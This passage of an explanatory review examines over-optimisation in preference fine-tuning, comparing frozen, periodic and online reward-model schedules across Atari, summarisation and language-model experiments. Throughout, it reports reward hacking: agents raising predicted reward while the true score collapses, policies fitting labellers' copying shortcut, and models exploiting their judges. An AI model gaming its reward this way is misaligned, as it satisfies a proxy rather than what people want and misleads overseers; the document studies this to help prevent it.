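which approaches $\alpha d$ as $k$ grows. With the same illustrative constants and $d = 20$, four rounds give 4.62, twenty give 7.92, and no number of rounds gives more than 10. Gao and colleagues rejected this form because it extrapolated substantially worse to larger distances. Its behaviour over short stretches is more plausible, though, and short stretches are what matter for very frequent labels. The value of going from one round to four is similar under either formula, but the value of going from twenty to several hundred depends almost entirely on which one is right.

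### Dividing a fixed budget

The derivation assumes that each round has enough labels to train an equally good reward model. With a fixed label budget, more rounds mean fewer labels in each. In the gold-reward simulation, reward models needed roughly 2,000 labels to do much better than chance. If a developer divided 20,000 labels into twenty rounds of 1,000 and trained each reward model only on its own round's labels, the models would be nearly useless even though the labels were fresh.

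Pooling the labels from all rounds so far largely avoids this problem, since the third reward model would have 3,000 labels. The threshold may also be lower for newer models.

Above the threshold, a developer has to weigh weaker reward models against shorter stretches. In the worked example at $d = 20$, four rounds would each use a quarter of the labels. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.5, four rounds still beat one as long as $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ remains below about 0.28, nearly twice its original value. If $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ stays at 0.15, $\alpha$ can fall to about 0.29. Four rounds can therefore beat one even with considerably weaker reward models, but theory doesn't yet give the best number of rounds for a given budget, because there is no law for how either constant depends on the number of labels.

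### When the proxy leaves something out

In the cases so far, the reward model could learn all the information in the labels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a harder case, in which every proxy must omit something people care about.

Their example is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement together, utility climbs to 20, when all four equal 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and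 the other two are zero, which leaves utility at 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a proxy can reduce utility without limit. They assume that the proxy rises with every attribute it includes and that the optimiser pushes it as high as it can go. Utility then eventually falls below any given level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and the set of feasible states at or above any given utility is compact. Compactness roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The result holds for every choice of included attributes and every method of optimisation, but it is not guaranteed without compactness.

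Updating the proxy can prevent the loss, but only under further assumptions. In the model, the designer observes the state at regular intervals and can then replace the proxy or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, the designer's best worst-case strategy is to switch the system off immediately, because it might destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before the designer can react.

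Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as much as it must to improve the included ones. They also assume that utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex. The designer should then include in the proxy the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use. Any change that raises this proxy also raises utility, as long as the state stays close enough to the current one. In the recommender example, the designer would include revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then stop.

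The guarantee holds only if the system stays within that neighbourhood until the next update, so it depends on the system's speed multiplied by the time between updates. A system that changes half as fast needs updates half as often. In preference fine-tuning, the equivalent is how far the policy moves between corrections, not how many days or training steps pass. If the optimiser can also hold all the omitted attributes constant, the designer can reach the best feasible state by always including the most and least valuable attributes in the proxy.

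Developers of language models meet these conditions only in part. The designer in the theorem sees the whole state and knows which attributes matter most, whereas a developer depends on labellers, who may overlook the same things as the reward model. If labellers never check citations, citation accuracy is an omitted attribute in every round, and fresh labels won't help. A policy's changes also aren't guaranteed to be efficient in the required sense. However, a KL penalty or early stopping prevents the complete optimisation that the unlimited loss requires.

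### How many rounds are enough?

Recent theory suggests that a few rounds of labelling can suffice if each is large enough. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that collects a batch of labels on the current policy's answers, updates the policy on them directly, and repeats. Once the batches exceed a certain size, each update brings the policy closer to the target, and labels on its new answers are more informative about the remaining errors. Each tenfold reduction in error then takes a fixed number of extra rounds. With labels only on the starting policy's answers, the same reduction can take a hundred times as many labels if error is measured as the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's, or ten times as many if it is measured as KL divergence.

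In the worst case, however, the minimum batch size grows exponentially with how far the target may be from the starting policy. The analysis also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the target belongs to a simple class of policies. If the judges share a bias, the target has it too, and the policy converges on that target just as quickly.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, need only two stages of sampling. They measure coverage with a coefficient $D$. Take any two candidate reward functions and find their average squared disagreement on the starting policy's answers. $D^2$ is the largest factor by which their squared disagreement on a single answer can exceed that average. When $D$ is large, labels on typical answers can't rule out reward functions that are badly wrong about rare ones. To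 come within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable objective, their method needs a number of labels proportional to

$$\max\left\{\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\; \frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\right\}$$

times a factor for the complexity of the reward model. Poor coverage imposes a minimum, but once the developer has met it, greater accuracy costs no more than it would with good coverage. Earlier guarantees typically multiplied the two costs together.

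Labels collected in advance can work as well as fresh ones if they cover the right answers. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites a proof that an offline method also needs only on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels when its data cover the target policy. Kim and colleagues describe a sampler, designed before training, that guarantees convergence in two rounds without depending on the starting policy's coverage. The theoretical case for many rounds is therefore strongest when the starting policy rarely gives the answers that matter and the developer can't find them any other way.

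Research on bandits, in which a learner tries options and observes their rewards, also favours a few large batches. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) shows that the number of batches needed for near-optimal performance grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of trials, and that adjusting batch sizes along the way barely reduces this number. When the goal is to identify the best options, *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) finds that the number of batches grows with the logarithm of the problem's difficulty. Bandit learners observe the true reward with noise and have no learned proxy to exploit, so these results are only an analogy for preference fine-tuning.

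## What did the first experiments with frozen and refreshed reward models find?

In the first experiments, researchers trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots. These tasks come with a score, which researchers can hide from the agent during training and then use to measure how well it did. The score is the gold reward, and the agent's way of choosing actions is the policy.

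### Labels from an untrained player

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design that later work adapted for language models. People watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the model's scores. Labelling, reward modelling and agent training ran at the same time, so new labels concerned the agent's recent behaviour.

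Frequent labelling was affordable because a contractor needed only three to five seconds per label. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

The experiments on seven Atari games began with 500 labels on an untrained agent's play, then gradually slowed the rate of labelling. The early labels were meant to give a good reward model from the start, and the later ones to let it adapt as the agent reached new situations. The reward model was also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old ones would not outweigh the new.

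Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. One version collected all its labels at the beginning, on the untrained agent's behaviour. In these tests, a simulated labeller always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so the judgement gap was zero and any failure had to come from the reward model or the agent's training. The robotics tests used 700 labels and five runs per task. The Atari tests used 5,500 labels and three runs per game, although the version with early labels seems to have used only 5,000.

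The version with early labels performed poorly. Its reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the reward model probably learned much more from the early clips about losing points than about winning them.

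This is an extreme case of an offline schedule. The starting policy pressed buttons at random, whereas a language model already gives sensible answers before preference fine-tuning. A reward model should therefore learn much more about good answers from labels on the language model's answers than it would learn about good play from labels on random play.

The timing of labels also seemed to matter when people gave them. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only matched simulated feedback that used 40% fewer labels. One possible reason was that contractors worked at uneven rates, which concentrated their labels on a narrow part of the game. In a single run of one robotics task, the agent progressed irregularly because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, although the total number of labels was unchanged.

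### A frozen reward model that had seen skilled play

The early labels might have failed only because they were based on such poor play. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze a reward model that had learned from much better play.

They first trained agents on nine Atari games with a reward model that kept learning. Most of these agents also learned from recordings of an expert player. Training had 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, and the reward model stayed fixed within each round. The full schedule had 500 labels at the start and another 6,300 during training, at a rate roughly proportional to

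$$\frac{5}{T + 5}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps so far, in millions. This works out at about 50 labels per round at the beginning and five at the end. By the middle of the run, about three quarters of the 6,300 labels had arrived.

The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This gave the new agent a large advantage, because the reward model had already learned from all 6,800 labels, including many on skilled play. But the new agent didn't do significantly better on any game than the agents whose reward model had been learning alongside them, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

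In those three games, Ibarz and colleagues found that the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the true score plummeted. This is over-optimisation, which the gold-reward simulation measured in language models four years later.

The frozen reward model had as many labels as the original ever received, so a shortage of labels can't explain this result. But those labels covered the first agent's behaviour, and the second agent found other ways to raise its predicted reward. In the original runs, annotators could label such behaviour once the agent showed it often enough. The researchers saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but they found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

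They attribute some of the loopholes to imprecise timing. A label shows which clip was better, but not which moment in the clip earned the points. The reward model's total over 1,000 steps usually tracked the true score well, but its total over 25 steps was less accurate. If the model gives reward slightly too early, for example, an agent might be able to collect it repeatedly without ever finishing the action that scores.

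The frozen models failed badly in only three of nine games, and the plots show one run for each. The experiment also compared only two extremes, a reward model that never changed and one that changed 500 times.

The runs with human annotators come closer to testing an intermediate feedback frequency. People labelled clips about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, for roughly 40 batches over a full run. On most games, agents trained on these labels did about as well as those that received simulated labels after every round. A few dozen batches may therefore have been enough to match feedback after every round, although other differences between human and simulated labels could have hidden an effect of timing.

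Human labels did clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Breakout and Pong, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, which doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Random mistakes in 5–10% of labels also significantly hurt performance in that game.

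These were mainly judgement gaps, if the game score is what people wanted. New labels arrived throughout training, but they reflected the same standard as the old ones. In Pong, however, additional human labels improved the results significantly, so part of the problem there may have been too few labels rather than the wrong standard.

### Sixty thousand labels on summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* made the same comparison on text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The online runs used the schedule described earlier, which was about as front-loaded as the Atari schedule. Each of the 19 retrainings of the reward model started again from the pretrained language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

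In two style tasks, the model continued an excerpt from a book, and labellers chose the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. With 5,000 labels each, the two schedules performed about equally well. Labellers preferred the offline model's continuations 50% of the time for happiness and 48% for description, across 1,024 excerpts with three labellers each.

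These style runs come unusually close to the ideal comparison, because OpenAI adjusted the penalty weight to hold the KL divergence near a target, 10 nats for happiness and 6 for description. But fresh labels had little room to improve the results. An offline model with 20,000 labels beat one with 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time, so the reward model seems to have learned the task from very few examples. The policy also stayed fairly close to the starting policy, and labels on the starting policy's answers are most useful there.

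The schedules did produce different results on summaries, with 60,000 labels each. According to the results table, labellers preferred the online model 64% of the time on Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and 65% on news articles (CNN/Daily Mail). The introduction gives 71% for TL;DR without explaining the difference. The table is the better source because the paper describes how OpenAI obtained the figures in it.

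Each comparison used 1,024 articles, so the random choice of articles would shift these figures by only one or two percentage points. Labellers therefore clearly preferred this online model to this offline model. It is less certain that they would prefer the online model in another pair trained the same way, because separate training runs vary considerably and repeating them with human labels was expensive.

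Other comparisons in the same table suggest how large that variation could be. On TL;DR, an online model with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. On news articles, an online model with 60,000 labels beat one with 15,000 only 47% of the time. More labels should not make a model worse, so OpenAI suspected noise. If noise can move a result ten points below an even split, a result 14 or 15 points above an even split is good but not conclusive evidence, even though two datasets agree.

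The researchers also scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The online model scored about three points higher on news articles (28.7 to 25.6) but only 0.1 higher on TL;DR (11.2 to 11.1). They warned most clearly about the larger gap, which they said might be mostly noise.

Two design details make the advantage harder to interpret. The summarisation runs used fixed penalty weights, so the online and offline policies may have ended at different distances from the starting policy. OpenAI had also expected online collection to be crucial, so it required the same fast turnaround for the offline labels. This kept the comparison fair, but it removed the time to check labels before using them, which is one of the main practical advantages of an offline schedule.

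### What the labellers preferred

The online model learned to summarise mostly by copying whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on news articles. It usually skipped greetings and other preambles, which is why OpenAI called its models "smart copiers".

Labellers nevertheless preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on news articles. However, they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries 55% of the time on TL;DR and 60% on news articles.

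One explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 of the online model's were accurate, compared with 6 on each dataset for the original language model. They instructed labellers to penalise information that wasn't in the source, but the instructions did not mention copying.

The researchers didn't think this could explain why labellers so often rejected human-written summaries. They suspected that some labellers were mainly checking whether a summary was copied, which is a very quick check. On TL;DR, where labellers chose among four summaries, two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time. A researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time according to the appendix, or 46% according to the main text. By either figure, the labellers were applying a noticeably different standard from the researchers.

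OpenAI said the online setting made quality control harder, so nobody noticed the problem in time to penalise it. Scale AI, which supplied the labels, tested its workers by mixing benchmark questions with the real ones. The benchmark questions used the starting policy's answers, so they looked like real work at the beginning of training. As the policy changed, the two became distinguishable, and a worker could in principle take care only over the tests. The tests also didn't include the policy's new kinds of answers, where checks on the labellers mattered most.

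The copying also affects how to read the 64% and 65%, because the final comparisons used the same instructions as training and also came from Scale's labellers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* itself calls this practice "perilous". The comparisons show that the online model satisfied these labellers better, but not that it wrote better summaries. On TL;DR, the researchers found that the offline model was often inaccurate, so some of the improvement was probably real. The rest could come from fitting the labellers' shortcut more closely, a pattern that also appears in later work on models that exploit their judges.

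Training runs also need supervision, even when labels are collected frequently. During one run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model kept writing fluent text but learned to produce sexually explicit content, which the researchers had told labellers to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run.

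### From a stream of labels to batches

After these experiments, OpenAI decided to switch to collecting labels in periodic batches, partly for practical reasons. The online system ran labelling, reward modelling and policy training together, so a bug in one could break all three, and engineers often had to switch to offline training to find it. Batches would also give the labelling company more time to check its workers. The researchers cited a 2016 simulation of dialogue learning by Jiwei Li and colleagues, in which batched and online training had performed similarly.

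Stiennon and colleagues put the plan into practice the following year with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They labelled summaries from successive policies and retrained the reward model on all the labels so far, so their schedule was periodic, although they call it "offline". They had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample and did what seemed best at the time. Adding up the label counts in their appendix shows how the data changed over four generations of reward models.

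| Reward model | Labels so far | Labels involving a policy trained by reinforcement learning | Largest KL divergence of a labelled policy from its starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 0 | 0 nats |
| Second | 41,914 | 0 | 1.2 nats |
| Third | 47,145 | 2,599 | 3.2 nats |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 14,680 | 19.0 nats |

(The divergences of 1.2 and 3.2 nats come from best-of-$n$ sampling.)

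The over-optimisation curve described at the start used the third reward model. Only about 6% of that model's labels involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had moved 1.8 nats. The most heavily optimised policies on the curve moved much further, in one case to 250 nats, far outside the range that labellers had judged.

The last batch extended that range. Nearly half of its 17,564 labels compared two summaries from the same heavily optimised policy, either 9.4 or 19 nats from the starting policy. The final policies, trained against the fourth reward model, ended at 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. This time, labellers had already judged summaries from policies about that far from the starting policy.

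The last batch probably helped more because of the kinds of summaries it covered than because of its size. In a separate test, doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. The last batch increased the number of labels by 37%, which at that rate would raise accuracy by about half a percent.

Labellers preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time, even after adjustment for length. These figures are much lower than the previous year's 96%, but they are a more credible measure of quality because the labellers now shared the researchers' standard. On a set of two-way comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often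 as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Collecting labels in batches gave the researchers time to build that agreement. They trained each labeller, answered questions in a shared chat room, and gave regular feedback. In most batches they also included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same supervised model. The rate at which labellers preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant, which suggests that their standards weren't drifting. Labelling the training data took thousands of hours, compared with about five for an Atari game.

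The labellers' preference for copied text also changed, at least on Reddit posts. In 2019 they had preferred the first three sentences of a post to its human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, simple copying methods did poorly on TL;DR. This may be partly because the later study had filtered out many poor human-written summaries. On news articles, labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers examined a sample of these choices and generally agreed with them, so the earlier preference for copied news may not have been entirely a mistake.

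Stiennon and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on the same number of labels collected only on the starting policy's outputs, so their results don't show how much the repeated batches contributed. They had also changed the model size, the starting policy and how they supervised labellers since the previous study. Their work shows that a periodic schedule with only a few rounds can produce good summaries, and that slower collection can allow better judgements. It doesn't show that a periodic schedule reduces over-optimisation more than an online one with equally careful labellers would.

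## How much do repeated rounds of labels help language models?

Developers soon began to use repeated rounds of labels to remedy unreliable reward models. Wolf and colleagues call this practice iterated RLHF and trace it to a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Bai's team found that its reward models were unreliable at comparing high-scoring answers, and attributed this to a shortage of labels on such answers. It therefore collected new labels periodically, restarting the policy from its original weights in each round.

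Other developers adopted the method, but that is only weak evidence that it reduces over-optimisation. In 2025, Wolf and colleagues were still unsure whether repeated rounds solve the problem, postpone it, or just let the policy move from one exploit to the next.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues built a smaller version of the gold-reward simulation. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judge and supplied the gold reward. The prompts were instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback.

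In each round, the judge labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps against a new reward model. The researchers measured the proxy and gold rewards on 2,000 other instructions every 300 steps, and ran most variants with eight random seeds.

The KL penalty barely restrained the policy. With a weight of 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02 points, a difference that shifts the predicted chance of one response being preferred over another from 50% to 50.5%. Over-optimisation was severe in the first round, and gold reward collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the variants that restarted the policy from its original weights kept the gold reward positive even at large divergences. The zero point of a reward model's scores is usually arbitrary, so the absence of a collapse matters more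 than whether the reward is positive.

When each reward model trained on all the labels collected so far, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, and gold reward at a given KL divergence rose. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four.

The formula for $k$ rounds predicts some flattening. At a fixed distance, the gain grows with the logarithm of $k$, so the fourth round should add only about 40% as much as the second. However, the experiment does not test the formula closely, because the formula assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped. The evidence for the plateau also comes from only one round after the third.

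The first-round collapse happened much further from the starting policy than developers usually go. Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisation policies, for example, ended at 14 and 18 nats. Longer answers accumulate more divergence, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. But even at 256 tokens, the longest answer Wolf and colleagues allowed, 200 nats is about 0.8 nats per token. Their most dramatic result is therefore stronger evidence that nearly unrestrained training is dangerous than that extra rounds help in a cautious run.

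### Fresh labels or more labels?

Because pooling also increased the number of labels, Wolf and colleagues ran variants that kept the dataset the same size.

| Variant | Labels used to train the fourth reward model | Policy at the start of each round | Gold reward in the fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 4,000, from all four rounds | Original | Highest, especially at 50–200 nats |
| Mixed | 1,000, sampled from all four rounds | Original | Slightly higher than with the latest labels only |
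| Latest only | 1,000, on the third policy's answers | Original | Lower than pooled, but no collapse |
| Mixed, continuing policy | 1,000, sampled from all four rounds | Previous round's final policy | Average never above zero |

The latest-only variant provides the clearest evidence that fresh labels matter. Its first and fourth reward models trained on the same number of labels, and the policies trained against them started from the same weights and took the same number of steps. The main difference was which policy had written the labelled answers. Gold reward collapsed in the first round but not in the fourth. However, this variant had only four seeds because computing power was limited.

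The number of labels mattered too. The pooled and mixed variants both drew on all four rounds, but the pooled variant used four times as many labels and achieved higher gold rewards. Pooling may have helped more here than it would in a project with plenty of labels, because 1,000 labels may be too few to train a useful reward model, as in the gold-reward simulation.

Wolf and colleagues' experiment shows that fresh labels can work better than the same number of old ones. It does not show that a developer with 4,000 labels should spread them over four rounds, because they did not train a reward model on 4,000 labels of the starting policy's answers. Such an offline reward model might have avoided much of the first-round collapse.

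The small advantage of mixed labels over the latest labels fits the finding by Dandapanthula and colleagues that a reward model needs labels on ordinary answers as well as on the ones that training favours. Because the policy restarts in each round, it produces ordinary answers again before it reaches more unusual ones. Combining the reward models instead of the labels helped less. Averaging the scores or the weights of the reward models from all rounds did not clearly beat using the latest model, although averaging scores, or taking the lowest score, did almost as well as pooling the labels when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

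Average rewards can hide disagreements about the few highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore rescaled the proxy and gold rewards to the same mean and variance, then compared their whole distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the discrepancy fell as the policy approached the kinds of answers the judge had labelled, then rose as the policy moved beyond them. The rise was fastest in the first round. One would expect this if fresh labels mainly extend the range in which the reward model is reliable. However, the statistic can miss errors, because two reward models can have the same distribution of scores but rank individual answers differently.

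### Restarting or continuing the policy

The variant that started each round from the previous round's policy did worst. It over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward, and the judge sees little difference between the answers in each pair.

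The researchers got better results by starting each round from a weighted average of the policy's weights at the beginning and end of the previous round. Average gold reward then improved steadily, but the seeds that had over-optimised most did not recover. The method worked better with the larger reward model, perhaps because the policy deteriorated less in the early rounds.

These results are better evidence against long, weakly penalised stretches of training than against continuing from the current policy, as online schedules always do. Wolf and colleagues let the policy train for 6,000 steps between corrections, with almost no penalty, so it passed the peak in gold reward long before new labels arrived. An online schedule corrects the reward model after the policy has changed much less. Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart.

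A drawback of restarting is that every round has to repeat the progress of earlier rounds, so the policy can end up no further along than one round of training allows. If a run is limited by its number of steps rather than by its reward model, restarting discards useful work.

Repeated rounds also may not settle on a stable result. Wolf and colleagues connect them to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict, as when a traffic forecast leads drivers to choose other roads. A reward model changes the policy, and the policy's new answers become the next reward model's training data. The process is stable when retraining on the new answers produces the same reward model. A theorem guarantees convergence to a stable point under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers.

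Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.0001. In the exact solution given earlier, adding 0.1 to an answer's score at that weight would multiply its odds by an astronomical number. No real run reaches the exact solution at such a low weight, but the formula suggests that a stronger penalty should make successive rounds more stable, as well as limiting the damage in each one.

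### Periodic and online labels with a larger model

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared feedback schedules using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. They collected one simulated label for each of 200,000 training prompts, which covered subjects such as coding, mathematics and writing. The labels came from a reward model that was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. If its scores implied that people would prefer an answer 73% of the time, that answer had a 73% chance of being chosen. Even a perfect reward model could therefore not have predicted every label, which makes the simulation more realistic than one in which the higher-scoring answer always wins.

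The researchers measured each policy's win rate, the average probability that the judge would prefer its answer to the starting policy's on 1,000 held-out prompts. They tested four methods:

- an offline schedule;
- a periodic schedule, with a new round every 400 batches of 64 labels, or every 25,600 labels;
- an online schedule, with updates after every batch;
- the online schedule with an added rule for choosing which answers to compare.

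According to Asghari and colleagues, the other three methods did much better than the offline one. The online schedule with chosen comparisons did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched an offline policy that had used 200,000.

Some of this tenfold saving depended on choosing the comparisons, not just on how often labels were collected. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, reports that the periodic and plain online schedules both helped but did not close the gap between offline training and the best method.

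The periodic schedule also couldn't have shown any benefit at 20,000 labels, because its first round lasted for 25,600, all on the starting policy's answers. Until then it was an offline schedule. By 20,000 labels, the online schedule had updated its reward model about 300 times. Over the full 200,000 labels, the periodic schedule had about eight rounds. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter periods give larger improvements, but they report results for only one period, so their experiment can't show whether, for example, 5,000 labels per round would capture most of the online advantage.

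The offline method's label count leaves out the comparisons used to select its final policy. The researchers saved the policy every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. For the 200,000-label run, that required the simulated judge to make roughly 20,000 comparisons across about 20 versions. The best method had used the same number of labels in total when it matched the offline method. A developer without a simulator would have to pay people to make those comparisons.

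This selection is a form of early stopping based on the gold reward. If the offline policy over-optimised, the researchers would have kept a version from before most of the decline. Besides avoiding a late collapse, the other methods therefore reached a higher peak than the offline policy, or the same peak with fewer labels.

It is harder to say whether these models over-optimised less, because Asghari and colleagues don't report the reward model's scores alongside the win rates. Their KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent weights rather than to its starting point, so it slows the policy's change but doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually move.

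In both this experiment and that of Wolf and colleagues, the simulated judge that supplied the labels also scored the results, so neither experiment can measure the judgement gap, just as the gold-reward simulation could not.

### Choosing which answers to compare

The best method collected labels where its reward model was least certain. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. For every pair, 100 small networks attached to the main reward model each predicted the judge's choice. The pair on which their predictions varied most was then labelled.

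This differs from choosing pairs in which both answers are about equally likely to be preferred. If all 100 networks give each answer a 50% chance, their predictions don't vary, so the method wouldn't select that pair for labelling. If half of them give the first answer a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, a label would show which half is right.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The plain online schedule drew two of the 16 answers at random, so it would often have used labels on pairs like the first.

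An earlier experiment by largely the same group suggests that choosing comparisons well can help considerably even without answers from an updated language model. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) improved a reward model while taking every answer from the same fixed language model. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, draws a plausible reward function at random, picks the answer it rates highest, and repeats the process to find a second answer to compare with the first. It reached high performance with far fewer labels than simpler ways of choosing comparisons.

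In the later experiment, Asghari and colleagues added the rule for choosing comparisons only to their online schedule, so the tenfold figure combines the effects of more frequent updates, fresher answers and better-chosen pairs. Testing the rule with offline training too would have separated its effect from that of the online schedule.

Choosing uncertain pairs should also help find some of the answers that a reward model overrates, before the policy gives them often. But it finds them only if the networks disagree about them. All 100 networks share most of their parameters with the main reward model, so they may well share its mistakes.

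### The thousandfold extrapolation

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels would be worth a billion offline labels, a saving of 1,000 times. They fitted the win rate after $n$ labels as

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for the offline method and the best online one. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the equivalent number of offline labels grows as $n^{\,b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}}$. Between 20,000 and one million online labels, $n$ increases 50 times and the offline equivalent increases 5,000 times (from 200,000 to a billion), so the ratio of the exponents must be about 2.2. In other words, the projection assumes that each doubling of online labels will continue to be worth about 4.5 times as many offline labels.

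The experiment measured the tenfold saving, but the thousandfold saving is a guess based on extending two curves to one billion offline labels, 5,000 times the largest number in the experiment. The formula assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100% and that neither the size of the policy nor the limits of its reward model cause a plateau. Small errors in the exponents would greatly change the projected saving. The Weekly Salt accepts the improvement within the simulator but doubts that the same scaling would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

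### Why online training rose and then fell

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while, then deteriorated sharply, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". They could avoid it by reverting to a policy from before the decline or by lowering the learning rate, but both gave worse results than their eventual solution.

That solution was a small change to the policy update. For each pair of answers, the reward model predicts the probability $p$ that the judge would choose the first. Training then adjusts the probability of each answer in proportion to a signal. The signals for the two answers are

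$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} - p + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant, which Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge". Without it, the signals cancel. If $p$ is 0.7, for example, the better answer gets 0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, they would get 0.25 and −0.15, so training would encourage the better answer more strongly than it discouraged the worse one.

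Asghari and colleagues don't explain why this prevents the fall. One possibility is that discouraging an answer lowers its probability without controlling which answers gain, and some of those may be worse than either of the two. If the answers were exact samples from the policy, adding a constant would make no difference on average, by a standard policy-gradient identity. But the researchers sampled each token from only the five most likely, so the constant should gradually shift probability towards those five and away from the many unlikely tokens that are never sampled in training.

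They also do not describe the fall as over-optimisation. If the reward model's score fell along with the win rate, something other than over-optimisation would be making the policy's training unstable. The nudge gives the reward model no new information about what the judge prefers, yet it stops the fall, which suggests that errors in the reward model were not the only cause. Researchers who compare schedules only by final performance could easily mistake this kind of instability for harm from frequent labels.

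### When updates make the reward model worse

Frequent updates can also damage the reward model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, trained small language models to solve mathematics and coding problems. The labels came from automatic checks of the final answers, not from people. A reward model learned to predict from a partial solution whether the finished one would be correct. Its predictions supplemented the check results during policy training.

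The researchers used Llama 3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, to compare a frozen reward model with one they updated on the latest policy's solutions. Simple updates made the reward model's accuracy fall quickly towards chance. The policy trained with the updated reward model then did worse than the one trained with the frozen reward model, even though the labels were fresh and, according to the automatic checks, correct.

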